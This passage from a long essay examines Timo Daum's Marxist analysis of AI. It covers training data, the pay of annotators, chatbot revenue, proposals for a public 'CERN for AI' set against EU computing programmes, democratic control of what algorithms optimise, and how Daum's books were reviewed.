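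Copyright holders received the $3,000 because they owned the rights, regardless of how long the writing had taken, so the payment is closer to rent than to wages. Licences work in a similar way. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Reddit's users had written the posts but got no share under the deal, which is what Daum means by a platform that earns from the activity of others.

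Sevignani thinks companies are looking for better text as well as more of it. He sees this as a motive for the cooperation between Microsoft, OpenAI and the newspaper publisher Axel Springer, which can supply articles that journalists have checked. A model that trains too much on the output of other models can deteriorate, so reliable human writing has become more valuable. Companies also need reliable descriptions of pictures, which Instagram users give Meta for free in the form of hashtags.

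People who use chatbots also contribute in the way Daum described. OpenAI may train on the conversations of private users unless they object, and Anthropic changed its terms in 2025 to allow the same. Someone who tells the model its answer was wrong does what the Echo's owner did by repeating the request. But with chatbots, this material improves a model that other people's writing had already made possible.

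### The annotators

Sachenbacher argues that data become profitable only through data work, meaning the paid work of producing, labelling and checking data for AI. He belongs to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers from 13 countries investigate their own working conditions. They report wage theft, isolation, sexual violence and psychological trauma. Their employers track them with performance targets, make them sign confidentiality agreements, and often hire people who are in no position to refuse. Daum had written that AI is also used to monitor the digital workforce, and in this case the monitored workers make the AI.

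The best-known pay figures come from a 2023 Time investigation, which reported that Kenyan employees of the contractor Sama took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. They labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could teach its systems to recognise them. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under its contracts, which Sama said also had to cover other costs, including more senior staff. Pay varies widely with the task. Mercor, an American company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train models, reported in 2025 that it paid more than $85 an hour on average.

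Sachenbacher's claim is too strong for the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from ordinary, unlabelled text. It is much more convincing for the later stage that turns the model into a useful assistant. In 2022 OpenAI published an experiment in which about 40 contractors wrote model answers and ranked the outputs of its models. After training on their work, a model with 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that people preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Daum's chain runs straight from user data to the algorithm and leaves out these contractors. Of everyone involved, they most clearly produce surplus value in Marx's sense, because a company buys their labour and sells the result.

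### Who pays for chatbots

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had recurring revenue of some $13 billion a year and that about 70 per cent of it came from consumers, mostly through subscriptions. Only about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million users paid. At the standard price of $20 a month, those 40 million people would bring in $9.6 billion a year, close to the reported 70 per cent. Anthropic earned about 80 per cent of its revenue from businesses.

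Both companies promise not to train on their business customers' data unless the customer agrees. Anthropic therefore makes most of its money from customers whose behaviour it does not, by default, use as raw material. These customers pay to use a machine, which is hard to reconcile with Daum's chain. The beginning of the chain still applies, since AI companies depend on material made by other people, whom they usually don't pay. But the chatbot business did not establish itself by selling predictions about users, which Daum placed at the end of the chain.

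Chatbot conversations may yet become important for advertising. Since December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with its chatbot to choose advertisements for them in most countries, and in February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT in the United States. OpenAI says that it keeps conversations private from advertisers and that advertisements do not influence the answers. But people who ask for help planning a week in Lisbon with two small children and €1,500 tell the company more than they would by searching for "Lisbon hotels", and a hotel would pay well to reach them.

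## A public laboratory for AI, and how the book was received

Daum ends the 2018 essay by calling for a "CERN for the digital world", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. This public, transparent research institution would serve no private business interest and would open the world's data collections, the platforms and humanity's accumulated knowledge to everyone. It would also be a place to debate what algorithms should aim at and agree on what to optimise.

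Daum likes the comparison because key technologies of the web come from CERN and are still in the public domain. CERN gave up its rights to the original web software in 1993, so anyone could build a website without paying for a licence. Its founding convention also requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

Daum's other model is the public library, which he had used in his 2017 book. He wrote there that Airbnb has the world's largest dataset on urban housing and keeps it secret. He suggested giving cities, researchers and civil society free access to anonymised metadata, just as a public library lends out a newly published book. The library journal BuB quoted this passage with approval. A city could use such data to find out how many flats in a street are let to tourists all year round.

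The essay extends this modest idea to all the big data collections, but the comparison with books is weaker there, because the records describe people who never agreed to let others read them. Removing names doesn't solve the problem. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 anonymous subscribers, so that outsiders could try to improve its recommendations. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that anyone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates could identify that person's record in 99 per cent of cases, even if two of the eight were wrong. A public laboratory would probably have to keep such records closed and let approved researchers run calculations on them, as statistical offices do. That would still be useful, but much less open than a library.

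### Two ideas of a CERN for AI

Others were already calling for a CERN for AI when Daum wrote the essay, including CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, which had begun campaigning for one earlier that year. Daum describes the usual version as a European project to keep up with the United States and China in the commercial use of AI, but he uses the name for a different proposal.

The two projects differ in what would count as success. If a European laboratory trained a model that helped a German software company win customers from Microsoft, the first project would have succeeded. For Daum, the profits would only have moved from Seattle to Germany, and the public would own no more than before. The history of the real CERN gives some support to both sides. Its founders wanted open, shared science, but in the early 1950s they also wanted to stop European physicists from leaving for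 America.

Sevignani warns that the first idea can easily displace the second. In its technology policy, the left may be drawn into the rivalry between states in the name of Europe's "digital sovereignty", or attack only the American giants and forget that capitalism tends towards monopoly everywhere. He refers to the 2025 EuroStack report, which proposes spending €300 billion over ten years to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Its lead author was the Italian technology expert Francesca Bria. Daum's essay cites her as a critic of digital capitalism who sees platforms as public infrastructure in private hands.

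### What the European Union has built

The European Commission has used the comparison with CERN at least twice. In July 2024 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. The council became RAISE, a "virtual institute" that coordinates AI research in existing institutions. It began in November 2025 with €107 million, roughly what Alphabet spent on property and equipment in an average twelve hours that year.

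Far more money is going into computers. By October 2025 the EU had selected 19 "AI factories", public supercomputing centres whose staff help users develop AI. The Commission puts public investment in these centres and their supercomputers at €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. Researchers, start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time. One of the centres uses JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, western Germany, that cost about €500 million and has some 24,000 Nvidia processors.

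In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. The Commission called them a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". The fund is part of a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe, and companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of that. In January 2026 the member states changed the rules of the EU's supercomputing body to let it support gigafactories, but the EU had not yet chosen the sites.

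This is the kind of CERN for AI that Daum distinguished from his own proposal. The Commission wants European companies to build competitive models, which those companies will own. The free computing time for researchers is closer to his idea, but users bring their own data and aims.

EU law has done more than the computing programme to open up the platforms' data, though in limited ways. The Digital Markets Act obliges Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines on fair terms, and in January 2026 the Commission began working out whether chatbot companies should get it too. But Daum explicitly did not want more competition as the solution. The Digital Services Act is closer to the library. Since October 2025, it has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms, but only to study risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content.

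The best European example of what Daum had in mind comes from Switzerland, outside the EU. In September 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public computer. They published the model with its training code and the details of its training data, so others can check, copy and change it. Apertus is much weaker than the best commercial models, which is unsurprising given its smaller budget.

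### Data are not enough

Daum's laboratory would open up data, because in 2018 data seemed to be the source of the platforms' power. Heiland, Schütt and colleagues (2024), in *Mythos der Maschine?*, argue that in generative AI the competition is now mainly about computing power and data centres. They call this debatable, since it assumes that models improve mainly by getting larger. But they also point out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 65 per cent of the market for cloud computing, which almost every new developer has to rent.

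If they are right, a data library alone would not give the public much power. Someone with free access to all of Google's records would still have to rent computers, possibly from Google, to train a model on that data. The EU's spending on computing is therefore sensible, even if Daum would object to its purpose.

Computers also make the library model harder to apply. Any number of people can use the same data at once, but an hour of processor time given to a cancer researcher is not available to a climate researcher. A public laboratory would therefore need a rule for deciding whom to turn away. The debate about aims that Daum wants would then be about who gets processor time.

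### Who sets the objective

The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy works out this part of the problem in more detail in *The Means of Prediction* (2025). He describes AI systems as machines for making decisions that score well on some numerical objective. The important conflict is therefore between the people who choose the objective and the people who have to live with the decisions. Whoever controls the "means of prediction" (data, computing power, expertise and energy) chooses the objective. Kasy wants democratic control, so that those affected by the decisions have a say in that choice.

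Suppose a job centre has one place left on a training course. Its software predicts that Anna has a 60 per cent chance of finding work without the course and an 80 per cent chance with it. Ben's chances are 20 and 45 per cent. If the objective is for as many graduates of the course as possible to find work, the place goes to Anna. If the objective is for as many people as possible to have work, it goes to Ben, because the course raises his chances by 25 percentage points and Anna's by only 20. The data and predictions are the same in both cases, and technical skill cannot settle which objective is right.

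Public ownership isn't enough either. In 2018 Austria's public employment service presented software that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their chances of finding work. It planned to concentrate its more expensive help on the middle group. The model gave women a lower score, other things being equal, because women had done worse on the labour market in the past. No private company profited from these decisions, but the jobseekers had no say in them. This is a good reason to take public debate, the second half of Daum's proposal, as seriously as the first half.

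Kasy's principle is also easier to apply to one system at a time. Uber's drivers, for example, could get a say in how the app assigns rides even if Uber still owned it. Daum starts with ownership, which goes deeper, but someone would have to take the platforms' data away from them. The essay doesn't explain who would do this or how. Kasy has a similar difficulty, since companies will not give up control of their objectives just because of a good argument. *Oxford-Ökonom*, a review in the German economics magazine Surplus, praised the clarity of Kasy's method but found that his book did not quite deliver the critique of power it promised.

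One proposal Sevignani mentions, a public-service internet modelled on public broadcasting, at least has a precedent for funding and supervision. German households pay a fee for public television and radio, and councils with members from parties, churches, unions and other groups supervise the broadcasters. The parties' influence has been a problem, and in 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and others close to the state could hold no more than a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, one of the national broadcasters. A public AI laboratory would need a similar rule, particularly if it held data on the whole population.

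### Reviews and citations

Reviews of *Die Künstliche Intelligenz des Kapitals* are hard to find, even though Daum had won a prize for his previous book less than a year before it came out. Reviewers discussed that previous book and a collection he contributed to, and some of their objections also apply to his work on AI.

The BuB review appeared in the late summer of 2019, about five months after the AI book, but it is about *Das Kapital sind wir*. The reviewer, Florian Ruhland, found the book well-founded, full of facts and sharply argued. He thought the chapter on a basic income was out of place, and he wanted more on how digitalisation changes old companies and institutions. He also noted that Daum was much more cautious in his proposals than in his analysis. This criticism is fair and also applies to the 2018 essay, which describes the platforms over several pages and the public laboratory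 in a few sentences. Ruhland's interest in the library passages is perhaps natural in a library journal. He mentions that the prize jury, too, consisted almost entirely of current and former librarians.

Ruhland particularly liked the discussion of how digital capitalism can make a profit when an extra copy of a digital product costs almost nothing. Daum answers that innovation, once occasional, has become permanent, so the temporary extra profit that Marx's mill owner made from a better machine can become continuous income. This explains how Google can stay ahead for years. It is less convincing for the economy as a whole, because in Marx's theory one company's extra profit comes at the expense of others.

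Wimmer (2019) reviewed *Marx und die Roboter*, the collection with Daum's chapter on AI, for the Berlin weekly Jungle World. His review, *Karl Marx und die Roboter*, does not mention Daum or discuss the chapter. He found the book exciting and its explanations of Marx's terms mostly good, but complained that it did not address how people could organise and resist. Daum's essay is open to the same complaint, because he tells the left to raise the question of property but names no union, party or movement that might do so and suggests no first step.

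Wimmer also agreed with the collection that the debate about digitalisation mostly repeated old ideas. He had a point about the forecasts, since people were already predicting offices without workers in the 1980s. But the comparison did not hold for the technology, which within a few years could do much of the writing and programming that offices had needed people for.

Later Marxist research has made little use of Daum, at least in PROKLA, a German journal of critical social science. Heiland and colleagues wrote the introduction to its AI issue in December 2024, and Sevignani's article appeared there in March 2026. Neither cites Daum, though Sevignani cites two other chapters of *Marx und die Roboter*, one of them his own. Both articles also draw on writers Daum used in 2018. Sevignani discusses Zuboff's behavioural surplus, while Heiland and colleagues rely on Srnicek and Crawford. The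 main reason they don't cite Daum may be that he wrote for general readers and took many of his concepts from other people, whom academics usually cite directly.

### From AI to planning

After the AI book, Daum wrote about related subjects. *Agiler Kapitalismus* ("Agile Capitalism", Edition Nautilus, 2020) is about the project methods of software companies and their spread into the rest of life. In 2021 he and Sabine Nuss, one of the editors of *Marx und die Roboter*, published *Die unsichtbare Hand des Plans* ("The Invisible Hand of the Plan"), a collection on coordination and calculation in digital capitalism. The sociology site Soziopolis reviewed it in *Planwirtschaft 2.0* ("Planned Economy 2.0", 2021).

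The collection is part of an old argument about economic planning. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist economy could not calculate rationally, because without markets for machines and materials it would have no prices to compare. Friedrich Hayek later added that the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that no central office could collect it. Defenders of planning can now point to digital companies such as Amazon, which forecasts demand and moves goods between hundreds of warehouses by plan. This reply is only partly successful, because Amazon plans within a market and can look up the price of a lorry or a tonne of cardboard.

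Daum is closer to current research on this subject than the missing citations suggest. Sevignani sees democratic planning as a way of using machine learning after capitalism, and thinks it could be participatory rather than centralised. Heiland and colleagues also think AI could be central to it. The laboratory in the 2018 essay, where people would agree on what algorithms should optimise, was already a small version of this idea. It is difficult to tell whether ChatGPT has changed Daum's mind about any of this, because texts by him on AI from 2022 or later are hard to find, as are reviews of the book.
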